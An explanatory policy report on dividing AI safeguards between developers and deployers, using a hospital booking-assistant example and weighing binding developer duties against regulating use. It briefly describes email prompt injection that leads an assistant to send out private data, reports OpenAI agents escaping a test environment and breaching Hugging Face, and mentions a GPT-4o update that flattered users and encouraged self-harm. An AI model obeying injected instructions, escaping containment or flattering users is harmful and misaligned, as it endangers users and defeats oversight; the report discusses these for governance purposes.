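# Developer safeguards and deployer controls for general-purpose AI

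## Who builds, who deploys, and what each can control

A general-purpose AI model, sometimes called a foundation model, is trained on broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks, such as drafting letters, writing software or answering questions. Only a few companies develop leading systems from scratch, because doing so costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Many thousands of other organisations deploy the finished models in settings that the developers did not choose and may never hear about.

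To help prevent harm, the developer that trains a model can keep dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests and monitor its service for abuse. The deployer, the organisation that uses the model, can limit what the model may do, check its output and switch it off. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how to divide this work, particularly about whether developers must keep their own safeguards when deployers also have controls.

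### The parties

The developer, which EU law calls the provider, is the company that trains a general-purpose model and decides how to release it. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to its customers. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives the examples of a hospital with a diagnostic tool and a bank that scores credit. There is often a downstream developer between the two, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model or builds it into a product. *Global AI Governance* (Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer) cites Salesforce and SAP, which have added such models to the business software they sell.

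Modifying a model is different from building it into a product. A firm modifies a model when it fine-tunes it, which means training the finished model further on new data. This can change both the model's abilities and its safeguards. A firm that only writes instructions for the model, or lets it look things up in a database, does not change the model itself.

The term "deployer" has no settled meaning. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the firm in the middle of the chain and calls the hospital or bank at the end the "user", so two proposals to regulate deployers may apply to different companies.

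One company can also hold all the roles. OpenAI trains models such as GPT-5 and offers the public ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, content processing and web access. In building that system, OpenAI does the work that a downstream developer would otherwise do. It is also a deployer when its staff use a model inside the company, often before any release. Outsiders know little about this internal use. Other supply chains are longer or divide the work differently. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) sets out seven arrangements, from a system that a company builds entirely in-house to one where the developer sells only code and the buyer uses it to train a model.

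### An appointment assistant, from training data to daily use

Suppose a hospital puts an appointment assistant on its website. Patients type requests in ordinary language, and the assistant finds a free slot and books it. The hospital buys the assistant from a software firm, which pays a developer for access to the underlying model rather than training its own. The firm's software sends each patient's message to the developer's servers through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another.

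The developer applies the first controls long before the hospital signs anything, and without knowing that a hospital will use the model. It collects text, images and other material from across the internet, removes duplicates, and can filter out what it does not want the model to learn, such as virology papers that might help someone do dangerous work in biology. Only the developer and the workers it hires to prepare the data can do this work and see the data, though the software firm may get a summary.

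In pre-training, the model acquires broad knowledge over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes its behaviour. People rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. The developer can also use adversarial training, which means attacking the model with trick prompts and training it to handle them. The resulting model might decline to explain how to build a bomb. That tendency is part of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that hold everything it has learned, so it can't be switched off separately. The software firm can do its own post-training only if the developer lets it fine-tune the model. If the firm fine-tuned the model on old booking calls, the model might become better at handling bookings but also, unintentionally, refuse less often.

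Each party can test for different problems. The developer looks for severe risks across every use it can think of. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they test models for severe risks and what they do when a model reaches a risk threshold. The developer's tests are unlikely to reveal that the assistant confuses two clinics with similar names. The software firm tests the assembled assistant, including whether it books the right clinic and what it does when the calendar is full. The hospital can run a trial with its reception staff, but that trial will not show whether the model could help somebody make a weapon.

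At release, the developer decides who gets access, in what form and on what terms. It also writes the documentation, often as a model card, which covers intended uses, test results and known failures. Teichmann describes how the software firm uses the model card for its own risk assessment and then writes instructions for the hospital. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why some important information is never passed on. Suppliers may withhold knowledge of a risk, probably for commercial reasons; they may not know they have created one; and some risks arise only when parts from different suppliers interact.

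Hosting means running the model on the computers that answer requests. A developer that hosts its own model handles every message, which gives it a second set of controls. It can screen inputs and outputs, limit the number of requests, investigate suspicious accounts and cut off customers.

How much the developer can see depends on the contract. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) sets different terms for customers who handle patient data under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law. Under these terms, OpenAI screens messages automatically but does not log their content for human review. It keeps only metadata, such as the type, date and confidence score of each warning, and it can suspend a customer whose warnings indicate persistent or material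 violations. The developer in the example might therefore learn that the software firm's account had set off eleven warnings in a week without being able to read any of the messages. OpenAI has since added options under which it may keep more. For particular customers and models, it can store content in encrypted logs that no person reviews unless the law requires it, or let staff read content that its classifiers flag when this is needed to investigate or prevent severe risks.

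Developers are still working out how much of their customers' use they need to see. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that some serious risks may show only across several interactions, while its existing checks for customers whose data it does not retain judged each interaction alone. It previewed an automated system to look for such patterns while keeping its promise not to retain those customers' data. Anthropic had instead required business customers to accept 30 days' data retention if they wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic later moved to relax that rule.

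The developer may also leave the hosting to a cloud company. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, copies other companies' models into accounts that it runs for its Bedrock service. The developers of those models have no access to the logs or to customers' prompts. For certain models, however, AWS requires customers to accept a setting that lets AWS retain their data and share it with the developer.

The software firm integrates the model into the hospital's systems. It writes the standing instructions that the model receives with every message, connects the assistant to the hospital's calendar and decides what else the assistant can access. A careful firm would let the assistant read free slots and enter bookings, but not open medical records. It could also add its own filters, or a rule that passes any message about chest pain straight to a nurse. The firm knows its own code and can read the conversations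 if the hospital agrees. It can't see the training data, or the weights if the developer hosts the model. Brown notes that a company in this position may lack the specialist skill to monitor the underlying model's risks or correct its errors.

In daily use, the hospital sets the assistant's purpose, trains receptionists, decides which bookings a person must check, and can withdraw the assistant. These measures, and the permission limits the software firm builds in, are deployer-side controls. OpenAI tells its health customers that monitoring their own end users is up to them. The hospital also learns things that neither the firm nor the developer can observe, such as patients repeatedly arriving on the wrong day. If the hospital reports this, the firm can correct its instructions, or report the fault to the developer if the model caused it. Without such reports, the developer knows the model's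 general weaknesses but not how the hospital uses it, the hospital doesn't know those weaknesses, and, as Reed and colleagues put it, no single actor has a complete picture.

### What "internal safeguards" can mean

A developer's "internal safeguards" can mean features of the model, features of the service around it, or the way the company governs itself. To see the difference, suppose a patient asks the appointment assistant how many painkillers would be fatal.

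The model may decline to answer and suggest a crisis line because the developer trained it to. This safeguard is in the model itself, so it comes with the weights no matter who runs them. If the model does start to answer, a separate filter on the developer's servers may block the text. This safeguard is part of the hosted service and works only on traffic that passes through those servers, though a cloud company or the software firm could run a similar filter.

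Suppose the developer's testers find, a week before launch, that the model often answers this question when it is asked in Polish. Somebody has to decide whether to delay the launch. Internal oversight is the people and procedures that bear on such decisions, including a risk function, internal audit, a board committee and channels for whistleblowers. It covers the company's conduct, and this extends to what the company does with models it has not released. A company could have excellent filters but nobody with the authority to stop a launch. OpenAI distinguished guardrails from oversight in a 2025 chart of its own measures, which listed blocklists and automated systems as guardrails and internal governance bodies as oversight.

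### Hosted access and open weights

A developer can keep a model's weights and sell access to the model, either directly or through a cloud company, or it can publish the weights. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter without the developer's servers. Most open-weight models are not fully open source, because their developers withhold the training data and code. Developers can also choose an intermediate form of release, such as giving access only to approved researchers.

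The software firm could instead have built the appointment assistant on an open-weight model and run it on the hospital's own machines. It would look much the same to patients, and the hospital might prefer it because their messages would never leave the building. The firm could adapt the model freely, and outside researchers could examine it. But messages would no longer pass through the servers of the model's developer. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its own model can monitor how customers use it, limit their requests, investigate suspicious activity, block offenders, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded, though it keeps these powers over any copy it hosts itself.

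*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, because existing copies keep working even if a site that distributes the model takes it down.

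What a developer does before release still matters, because it can filter the data, train and test the model, and choose how quickly to release it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes how Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners evaluated it first, wider access and an API followed, and Z.AI published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. A developer's internal oversight can govern release decisions like these, but not the people who later modify or host the model.

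| Control | When the developer hosts the model | When someone else runs downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Developer | Developer, before release |
| Trained refusals | Developer, who can retrain the model later | Developer, before release; anyone with the weights can then change them |
| Filters on messages and answers | Developer; the software firm can add its own | Whoever runs the copy, who can also switch them off |
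| Account checks, rate limits, suspension | Developer | Whoever runs the copy, for its own customers |
| Records of use | Developer, as far as the contract allows; software firm and hospital | Software firm and hospital |
| Correction of faults in the model | Developer, for all its customers at once | Developer can publish a new version, which each operator may ignore |
| Permissions, human review, staff training | Software firm and hospital | Software firm and hospital |
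| Oversight of the developer's decisions | Developer | Developer, up to and including the decision to release |

Legislators could require the developer to maintain the controls listed for it in this table, whatever the deployer does. These controls are safeguards in the model, safeguards in any service the developer runs, and oversight of its own conduct. Legislators could instead leave the controls voluntary, or treat them as secondary to the deployer's and place the main duties on the deployer, which chose the use.

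## The case for binding duties on developers

Supporters of binding duties think the law should require developers to maintain their own safeguards and oversight, however good deployers' controls are. They give four reasons. Some dangerous properties arise in training, where only the developer can find or change them. A flaw in one model reaches every product built on it. Developers are few and rich compared with deployers, many of which are small. And some harms involve no deployer.

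*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for binding duties on developers of "frontier" models, which it defined as highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Its contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, not all of whom endorsed every claim. Many laws and proposals at the time regulated the settings where AI was used, such as policing or critical infrastructure. The paper objected that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and that safeguards on a released model can fail. It added that models spread through theft, imitation and open release, and that rules for police forces and power companies would do little to stop a criminal who had obtained one.

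The argument became politically urgent in late 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Germany, France and Italy proposed exempting foundation models, and supporters of the exemption favoured voluntary codes of conduct. In response, researchers including Marcus, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed two open letters, one of them to the German government. Marcus quoted both at length in *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*.

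### Flaws that begin in training

A model's weights start out as more or less random numbers, which an algorithm adjusts repeatedly until the model's output matches the training examples. No programmer writes the resulting behaviour, and even experts largely cannot interpret the finished numbers, as Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers therefore have to test a model to find out what it can do. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that some abilities, such as unscrambling words, had improved quite suddenly as models grew, though researchers dispute this. They also pointed out that nobody can test every task a general-purpose model might perform.

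The signatories of the letter to the German government concluded that only developers could deal comprehensively with these risks, because only developers had access to the training data and knew how they had designed the guardrails and where the model was likely to be vulnerable. The signatories wrote that if developers didn't reduce the severe risks in the model itself, nobody would.

This argument is more convincing about fixing flaws than about finding them. Users often find flaws that developers missed. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, one user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. In the hospital example, the software firm could test the appointment assistant in Polish, discover that it names a fatal dose of painkillers, and block such answers with a filter. But the firm could retrain the model only if the developer allowed this or had published the weights,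 and even then it would have had no say in the original training data.

The premise would be wrong if outside firms could reliably find and remove dangerous abilities without the developer's data or help. If they could only find and block those abilities, the premise would still hold but matter much less, because a good enough filter would make retraining unnecessary.

### One flaw, thousands of products

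Attackers can hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant reading it mistakes them for its user's commands and sends out private data. Suppose 1,000 firms have built products on a model that is highly vulnerable to this attack. If each firm adds its own defence and 95% of the defences work, 50 products are still exposed. A developer that hosts the model could train it to resist the attack and improve all 1,000 products at once. This is why the signatories of the broader 2023 letter called foundation models a possible "single point of failure" for thousands of applications.

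The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, made the same argument in *Protect the EU AI Act* during the negotiations. It argued that biased training data would lead to more discriminatory output whatever product makers did, and that a more accurate model would make every product built on it more reliable. It gave no figures for how much of the bias a product maker could correct.

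A flaw in a model may do little harm in some products. A hospital's booking assistant may be as easy to manipulate as any other, but it can leak little confidential information if it can only read free slots and enter bookings. Central control can also spread mistakes. OpenAI used it to distribute the flattering version of GPT-4o as well as to withdraw it.

Researchers could test whether a widely used model is a single point of failure by counting the products in which they could still exploit one of its known flaws. If instructions, filters and limited permissions prevented this in nearly all of them, including those of small firms, the model would not be a single point of failure for regulatory purposes.

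### Few developers, many deployers

The broader letter's signatories estimated that rules for developers of high-impact models would cover fewer than 20 companies worldwide, each capitalised at more than $100 million, compared with thousands of potential deployers in the EU. They thought the developers could afford to manage the risks, but that small deployers lacked the technical means. Without duties on developers, they warned, European companies that used the models would become "liability magnets". The Future of Life Institute noted that the European Digital SME Alliance had raised the same concern on behalf of 45,000 enterprises.

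A developer can run a difficult test once, with full knowledge of the model, whereas thousands of deployers would each have to run it with less knowledge of it. A regulator can also examine 20 developers much more closely than several thousand deployers.

The figure was the signatories' own estimate, however, and it depends on which developers the law covers. Legislators often decide this with a compute threshold, a rule that applies once a model's training has used more than a set number of operations. A low threshold would cover university spin-offs and small open-source projects, for which the premise is false. To address this, the Mozilla Foundation proposed during the EU negotiations that duties be scaled to the developer, and that small companies and research non-profits releasing open-source models be allowed to apply for waivers. A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate as developers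 learn to train equally capable models with less computing.

To refute the premise, one would need to show that the covered developers were numerous or small, or that their duties cost more than they saved deployers. The savings would be small if, for example, deployers had to repeat most of the developer's tests because the results changed with each use.

### Harms without a deployer

A thief can copy a model's weights before the developer has sold access to anyone, and a model can cause damage during testing or internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI (2026), an institute for AI law, listed this among several containment failures that summer. The developer may count as a deployer when it uses its own model, but there is no separate deployer. A law that placed duties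 only on customers would therefore not cover these cases.

A criminal who downloads an openly released model and runs it at home won't carry out risk assessments just because a statute requires deployers to. Ramakrishnan observes that product liability, the body of law on defective goods, may also fail to cover internal use, theft and many open releases, because it generally depends on a commercial sale or distribution. US legislators have begun to include such events in draft laws. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a federal bill from the office of Rep. Trahan, defines "critical safety incident" to include theft of a frontier model's weights and loss of control of the model.

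One clear case is enough to establish that such harms exist, so the dispute is about how much they matter. A public record of serious incidents could help settle it. If nearly all the damage passed through a deployer that could have prevented it, or if existing law on negligence and computer crime already made developers careful, the existence of such harms would give little reason for new duties. Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. His argument is a reason to doubt the most alarming forecasts, but developers did the engineering, so it hardly justifies exempting them.

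### From the premises to a duty

If the premises hold, developers are the only party that can reduce some risks, or are by far the best placed to do so. To justify a legal duty, supporters must also show that developers would do too little voluntarily and that the duty would do more good than harm. The 2023 signatories believed that self-regulation would fall far short because a single unsafe model could endanger the public even if most companies behaved well. Anderljung and colleagues also expected that voluntary measures would not be enough, but warned that overregulation could stifle innovation.

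The premises also support different duties. The opacity of training is a reason to require testing, and perhaps records of the training data. The risk of theft is a reason to require security, and accidents inside the company are a reason to require internal oversight. None of these reasons is enough to justify requiring developers to hold a licence or pay for every harm their models cause.

Deployers keep their duties too. A perfectly trained model could still book patients into the wrong clinic if the software firm connected it to the wrong calendar. The Future of Life Institute accepted in 2023 that product makers and deployers would have to reduce the risks of their own uses.

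Some supporters of developer duties would rely on courts rather than regulators, expecting developers to take care if injured people can sue them. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, held roughly this view in 2024, when regulation seemed premature. Because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging, Ramakrishnan would keep liability but add legal duties to investigate and reduce risks beforehand, with independent parties empowered to check. The threat of lawsuits can discourage a developer from investigating its own model, because whatever it finds may become evidence against it. Liability also works poorly for very large harms. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay for no more than a tenth of it, and once the company expects to go bankrupt, it may take on even riskier projects to save itself.

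### What supporters ask for

The Future of Life Institute now puts much of its effort into liability. In July 2026 it published two model bills for US states, both limited to developers of frontier models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would impose strict liability, so a developer would pay for catastrophic harm caused by its model no matter how careful it had been. The harm would have to involve at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that published its model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

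This bill would exempt deployers from liability under its own terms, but they could still be liable under other laws. It would also void contracts that make deployers cover the developer's liability. The institute says that developers routinely use such contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that can't test or fix the model. Its other bill, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), would treat the developer as the manufacturer of a product. Deployers could share liability under that bill according to their contribution to the harm.

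Ramakrishnan disagrees with the institute about strict liability and prefers ordinary negligence, under which a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Many benefits of a general-purpose model go to people who never pay the developer, and a company that had to pay for every harm might withhold useful abilities. The institute answers that victims can't prove carelessness when the company holds the evidence. Ramakrishnan would ease that problem by letting a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to commit suicide.

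Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, wants a federal regulator instead. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its blueprint of August 2026, would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework and name an officer responsible for it. The framework would have to address five areas of risk:

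- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier AI, but ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no US law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It proposes that the government set binding minimum standards. Government examiners would test models and inspect companies' practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. They would check both whether a developer follows its safety framework and whether the framework is good enough. If a competent market develops, accredited private firms could take over some of the checks on whether developers follow their frameworks, but the government would always judge the frameworks themselves.

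Developers would also report confidentially every quarter on how far they had automated their own AI research, and within four business days of any major change. These rules would apply to models used only inside the company. In an emergency, senior officials could halt development or use of a model for 72 hours, and would have to go to court to extend the order. Meeting the federal standards would not protect a developer from lawsuits, and states could still pass stricter rules. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

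Support for mandatory duties has spread well beyond advocacy groups. In September 2026, 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, called for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. In October, about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, said that voluntary commitments were not enough. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reported that they wanted developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight.

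In the EU, where developers already have legal duties, campaigners now focus on enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described a letter to EU leaders from three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the groups want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much computing power developers used and how their models performed in tests.

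## The case for controlling uses and leaving development free

Opponents of binding duties on developers would leave companies free to build and release general-purpose models, and would apply the law to how people use them. On this view, a person who uses a model to commit fraud, or a bank that uses one to discriminate against borrowers, should be held responsible for doing so. The developer should not be held responsible merely because it made the model.

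The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a leading advocate of this view in the United States. It opposes most laws that would make safety work by developers compulsory, but it does not object to safeguards themselves. It has praised Black Forest Labs, a developer of open-weight image models, for publishing its safety evaluations and for further training that reduced its models' vulnerabilities by up to 98%.

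### Computers, protocols and hammers

Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, argues from the history of technology in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). He points out that no single law governs how companies build computers, but the law punishes people who use a computer to commit a crime. An act of Congress in 1992 helped start the internet boom without burdening the development of TCP/IP, the rules by which computers on a network exchange data. Legislators also left alone HTTP and SMTP, the protocols behind websites and email. Engineers could build on these protocols freely, and anyone who used the result to break the law was liable, whatever the technology. Perault likewise says that courts punish people who attack others with hammers, but no separate body of law dictates how to make hammers.

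Perault also argues that existing law already covers most of the harmful conduct. Statutes on fraud, civil rights, antitrust and deceptive trade practices contain no exception for AI. Prosecutors may need technical training, and agencies may need to share information, but neither requires a new law about how companies build models. A swindler who uses a language model to write to thousands of pensioners is guilty of fraud whether or not the developer filed a safety plan, and an investigator who can trace the letters helps the pensioners more directly than the plan does.

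Rules on development would fall hardest on startups, which can't assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance as a large company can. Perault therefore expects such rules to leave consumers with fewer developers to choose from. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warns that if AI becomes powerful enough to be catastrophic, rules on development could create an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society, and that the rules might be impossible to undo.

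In the a16z podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026), the firm's chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, cited US computer crime law as a precedent for regulating AI's use rather than its development. He said that writing malicious software is not itself a crime in the United States, but sending it out to compromise other people's computers is. Security testers use many of the same techniques to find weaknesses before criminals do, and a rule against writing the code would stop them too. Ramaswamy thinks it is just as hard to tell good uses from bad ones by looking at an AI model as by looking at code.

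### Definitions, doubt and open weights

Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, said in the same podcast that a law on development has to describe what it covers, and that "AI" has no single definition. He thinks past definitions already look silly. Bad definitions create loopholes, and they can also cover far too much. *Regulating "AI" Is Confusing* points out that the definition in a US executive order would include the autocorrect in Microsoft Word from nearly 20 years ago.

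Laws on frontier developers avoid covering autocorrect by setting thresholds for computing power or spending, although these may go out of date. A rule for deployers also has to define AI if it applies only when they use it. The difficulty of defining AI is therefore a reason to prefer laws that don't mention it, such as fraud law, to new rules for either developers or deployers.

Casado also objects that legislators don't yet know a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Casado cited Dawn Song, a security researcher at Berkeley, who considers this an open research question. Casado allowed that rules on development might be worth discussing if somebody showed that developers could create something they couldn't contain, but said in January 2026 that nobody had. Six months later, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. This is the kind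 of evidence Casado asked for, though it doesn't prove that developers can't contain such models in general.

The firm also says that uncertainty about future rules does damage before any rule takes effect. Ramaswamy counted about 1,200 AI bills in US states. Casado knew of an investor who had just withdrawn an offer to fund a startup because of uncertainty about regulation, and losing the money would probably kill the company. He believes the same uncertainty stops leading American developers from publishing the weights of strong models, so startups and academics turn to Chinese ones. Among the startups that pitch to him and use an open model, about 80% use a Chinese one. A Chinese developer could exploit this dependence by keeping its best model to itself for six months before releasing it.

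Legal doubt would plausibly affect open-weight developers most. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) explains that a company that controls access to its model can handle licensing rules, export controls or uncertain liability more easily than one that has published the weights. But Casado's observations can't show how much regulation contributes. Casado also blamed copyright lawsuits, and said that the runner-up in a technology typically releases its work openly while the leader does not. Meta, which has long championed open models, cited "novel safety concerns" when it suggested that it might keep its most capable ones closed.

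The firm has money at stake. By a16z's own account, Casado invests in advanced AI systems and the computing behind them. The firm says it speaks for "Little Tech", but *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (Masnick, 2026) notes that its co-founder Marc Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), a critical survey of the firm's investments, reports that the firm also helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a type of US campaign group that can spend without limit. These interests are a good reason to look for independent evidence of what the firm reports about startups, but a weaker reason to dismiss the legal argument, which some scholars share. For example, *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) also recommends that regulation target use cases and impact.

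### The European version

France, Germany and Italy relied on much the same reasoning when they tried to keep foundation models out of the EU's AI Act. In their joint paper of 18 November 2023, they argued that the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology. Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral, which stood to gain from an exemption, made a similar objection that month in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. Mensch wrote that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage", and compared models to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware rather than the language.

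The three governments still wanted some constraints on developers. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct and opposed "un-tested norms", according to Rinke's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*. Developers would publish technical sheets describing their models, the intended uses and the results of bias studies. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, a European body would draw up guidelines, and companies would face sanctions only after repeated breaches. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports that the code would be open to large and small companies and would bind those that signed it.

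The European Parliament insisted on putting rules in the text of the law, and largely succeeded. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties directly on providers of general-purpose models. Codes of practice remained in a smaller role, as a way for providers to show that they comply.

One of those duties is to report serious incidents, and here the three governments had a point. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, which it distinguishes from the models inside them. Harm usually becomes visible in a particular system, such as a hospital's booking assistant, and an incident is harder to define for the model alone. Legislators can still write a definition for models, however, as the US Frontier Act bill would.

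### Enforcing old laws or writing new ones

"Regulate use" can mean enforcing existing law against wrongdoers or writing new rules for deployers. If a hospital's appointment assistant gave later appointments to people with foreign names, patients could bring a claim under existing civil rights law. A new rule for deployers might require the hospital to assess that risk in writing before it switched the assistant on, even if nothing ever went wrong.

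The firm a16z mainly wants enforcement. Its paper *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* asks the Justice Department and other agencies to work out how current law applies to AI, identify gaps and recommend specific fixes. It also asks Congress to give those agencies the money and technical staff to bring cases.

A Texas bill, HB 1709, shows how far rules for deployers can go. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), it would have required developers, distributors and all business users except small ones to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs or to services such as banking and healthcare. Legislators considered the bill until March 2025, and bills with the same basic framework have appeared in at least a dozen states.

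The bill defined "decision" so broadly that a company might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. It might also have needed one to draft the job description with a language model's help. Deployers would also have had to answer technical questions that even AI researchers might struggle with. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that rules on use can be considerably more onerous than rules on development, because they cover many more companies and activities. Perault's concern for small firms therefore supports enforcing existing law but counts against a bill like this one.

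Enforcement works best when somebody has deliberately done wrong and the authorities can find them. The Hugging Face breach is a harder case because it happened during OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI says it was unintentional. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, still thinks existing law on cyberattacks may be enough if the authorities enforce it and adapt it to AI, according to Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (2026). His view is notable because his company was the victim, though it also runs a platform for open models, which new rules might restrict.

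Laws against hacking generally punish people who break in on purpose. In a remark published in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), the legal scholar Zephyr Teachout complained that many people were treating OpenAI's denials of intent as if they settled the matter. If legislators adapted these laws to punish a developer for failing to contain its own agents, they would in effect impose a duty on development.

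Old laws can also be unpredictable when officials apply them to new technology. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The department lifted the restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. According to Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, the restrictions at first applied only to non-Americans, but Anthropic decided it could comply only by blocking everyone. Investors who dislike regulatory uncertainty are unlikely to prefer this to a clear statute. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency instead.

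Even a16z would regulate development to some extent. Its roadmap would require developers of the more powerful base models to disclose basic facts, such as the period their training data covers and the models' intended uses. A federal office would test for dangerous capabilities. If necessary, AI Frontiers would go further and require frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations before releasing a model and to document the decision to release it. These proposals would give the government more information about a model, but no power to reject the developer's safeguards as inadequate.

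### Cars, medicines and aircraft

Governments regulate the design of many products, and supporters of developer duties prefer these as precedents. Around June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for binding rules on AI like those for cars, aircraft and drugs. Perault put this comparison to Casado in the podcast. Casado replied that the law already regulates a computer when somebody installs it in an aircraft. The extra rules depend on where the computer is used, so the same computer in an office needs no approval from an aviation authority.

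Cars and medicines have known purposes. A regulator can specify a crash test because people will drive the car on roads, and can ask whether a medicine treats a particular disease at a particular dose. Nobody can write an equivalent test for everything a general-purpose model might do. An article in Fortune (2026) raises the problem of how a regulator could predict what a system will do with a tool that doesn't yet exist, and recommends continuous evaluation in real use, closer to the way governments regulate driving or medical practice.

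Ball and Ramakrishnan also think drug approval is a poor model for AI, but for a different reason. What a manufacturer does after a medicine leaves the factory rarely makes that medicine more dangerous. A failure inside a bank, however, can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, and they think a frontier developer is more like a bank. They would therefore have regulators supervise the largest developers as companies instead of approving models one at a time.

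The lack of a known purpose is a good argument against licensing models as if they were drugs, but not against every duty on developers. Lawmakers can regulate a dangerous property without knowing how people will use it. Explosives are useful for mining, demolition and film-making, yet US law requires their manufacturers to hold a licence. AI Frontiers accepts that the law also restricts some software, since courts have held developers liable for programs that facilitate piracy and governments control exports of intrusion software. But it would confine such restrictions to tools that have an unlawful design or no plausible lawful use. A general-purpose model that is very good at hacking fits neither category, because it also has many lawful uses.

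The comparison with hammers fits open-weight models better than hosted ones. A developer that hosts its model runs it for every request and can refuse, whereas a toolmaker plays no part in what happens after the sale. Perault asked Casado about companies like OpenAI, which builds models and also offers ChatGPT, and Casado classed even a chatbot built for fraud as a matter of use. By that reasoning, the law could regulate a developer's filters and account checks as part of its service without regulating how it trains the model. The comparison is imperfect even for published weights, because a developer, unlike a toolmaker, may discover what its product can do only after release.

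Ramaswamy would wait for risks to emerge before writing rules, arguing that nobody in 2000 could have foreseen what social media would become. The Los Angeles Times shows that governments have often regulated in that order, sometimes with great harm. Doctors had identified black lung, a disease of coal miners, by the mid-19th century, but federal oversight of the coal dust that causes it began only in 1969. Waiting makes more sense when later rules can still correct the problem. Rules on coal dust could at least protect the next generation of miners, but no later rule could recall the copies of a dangerous model that people had already downloaded.

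## The case for dividing duties by who can prevent the harm

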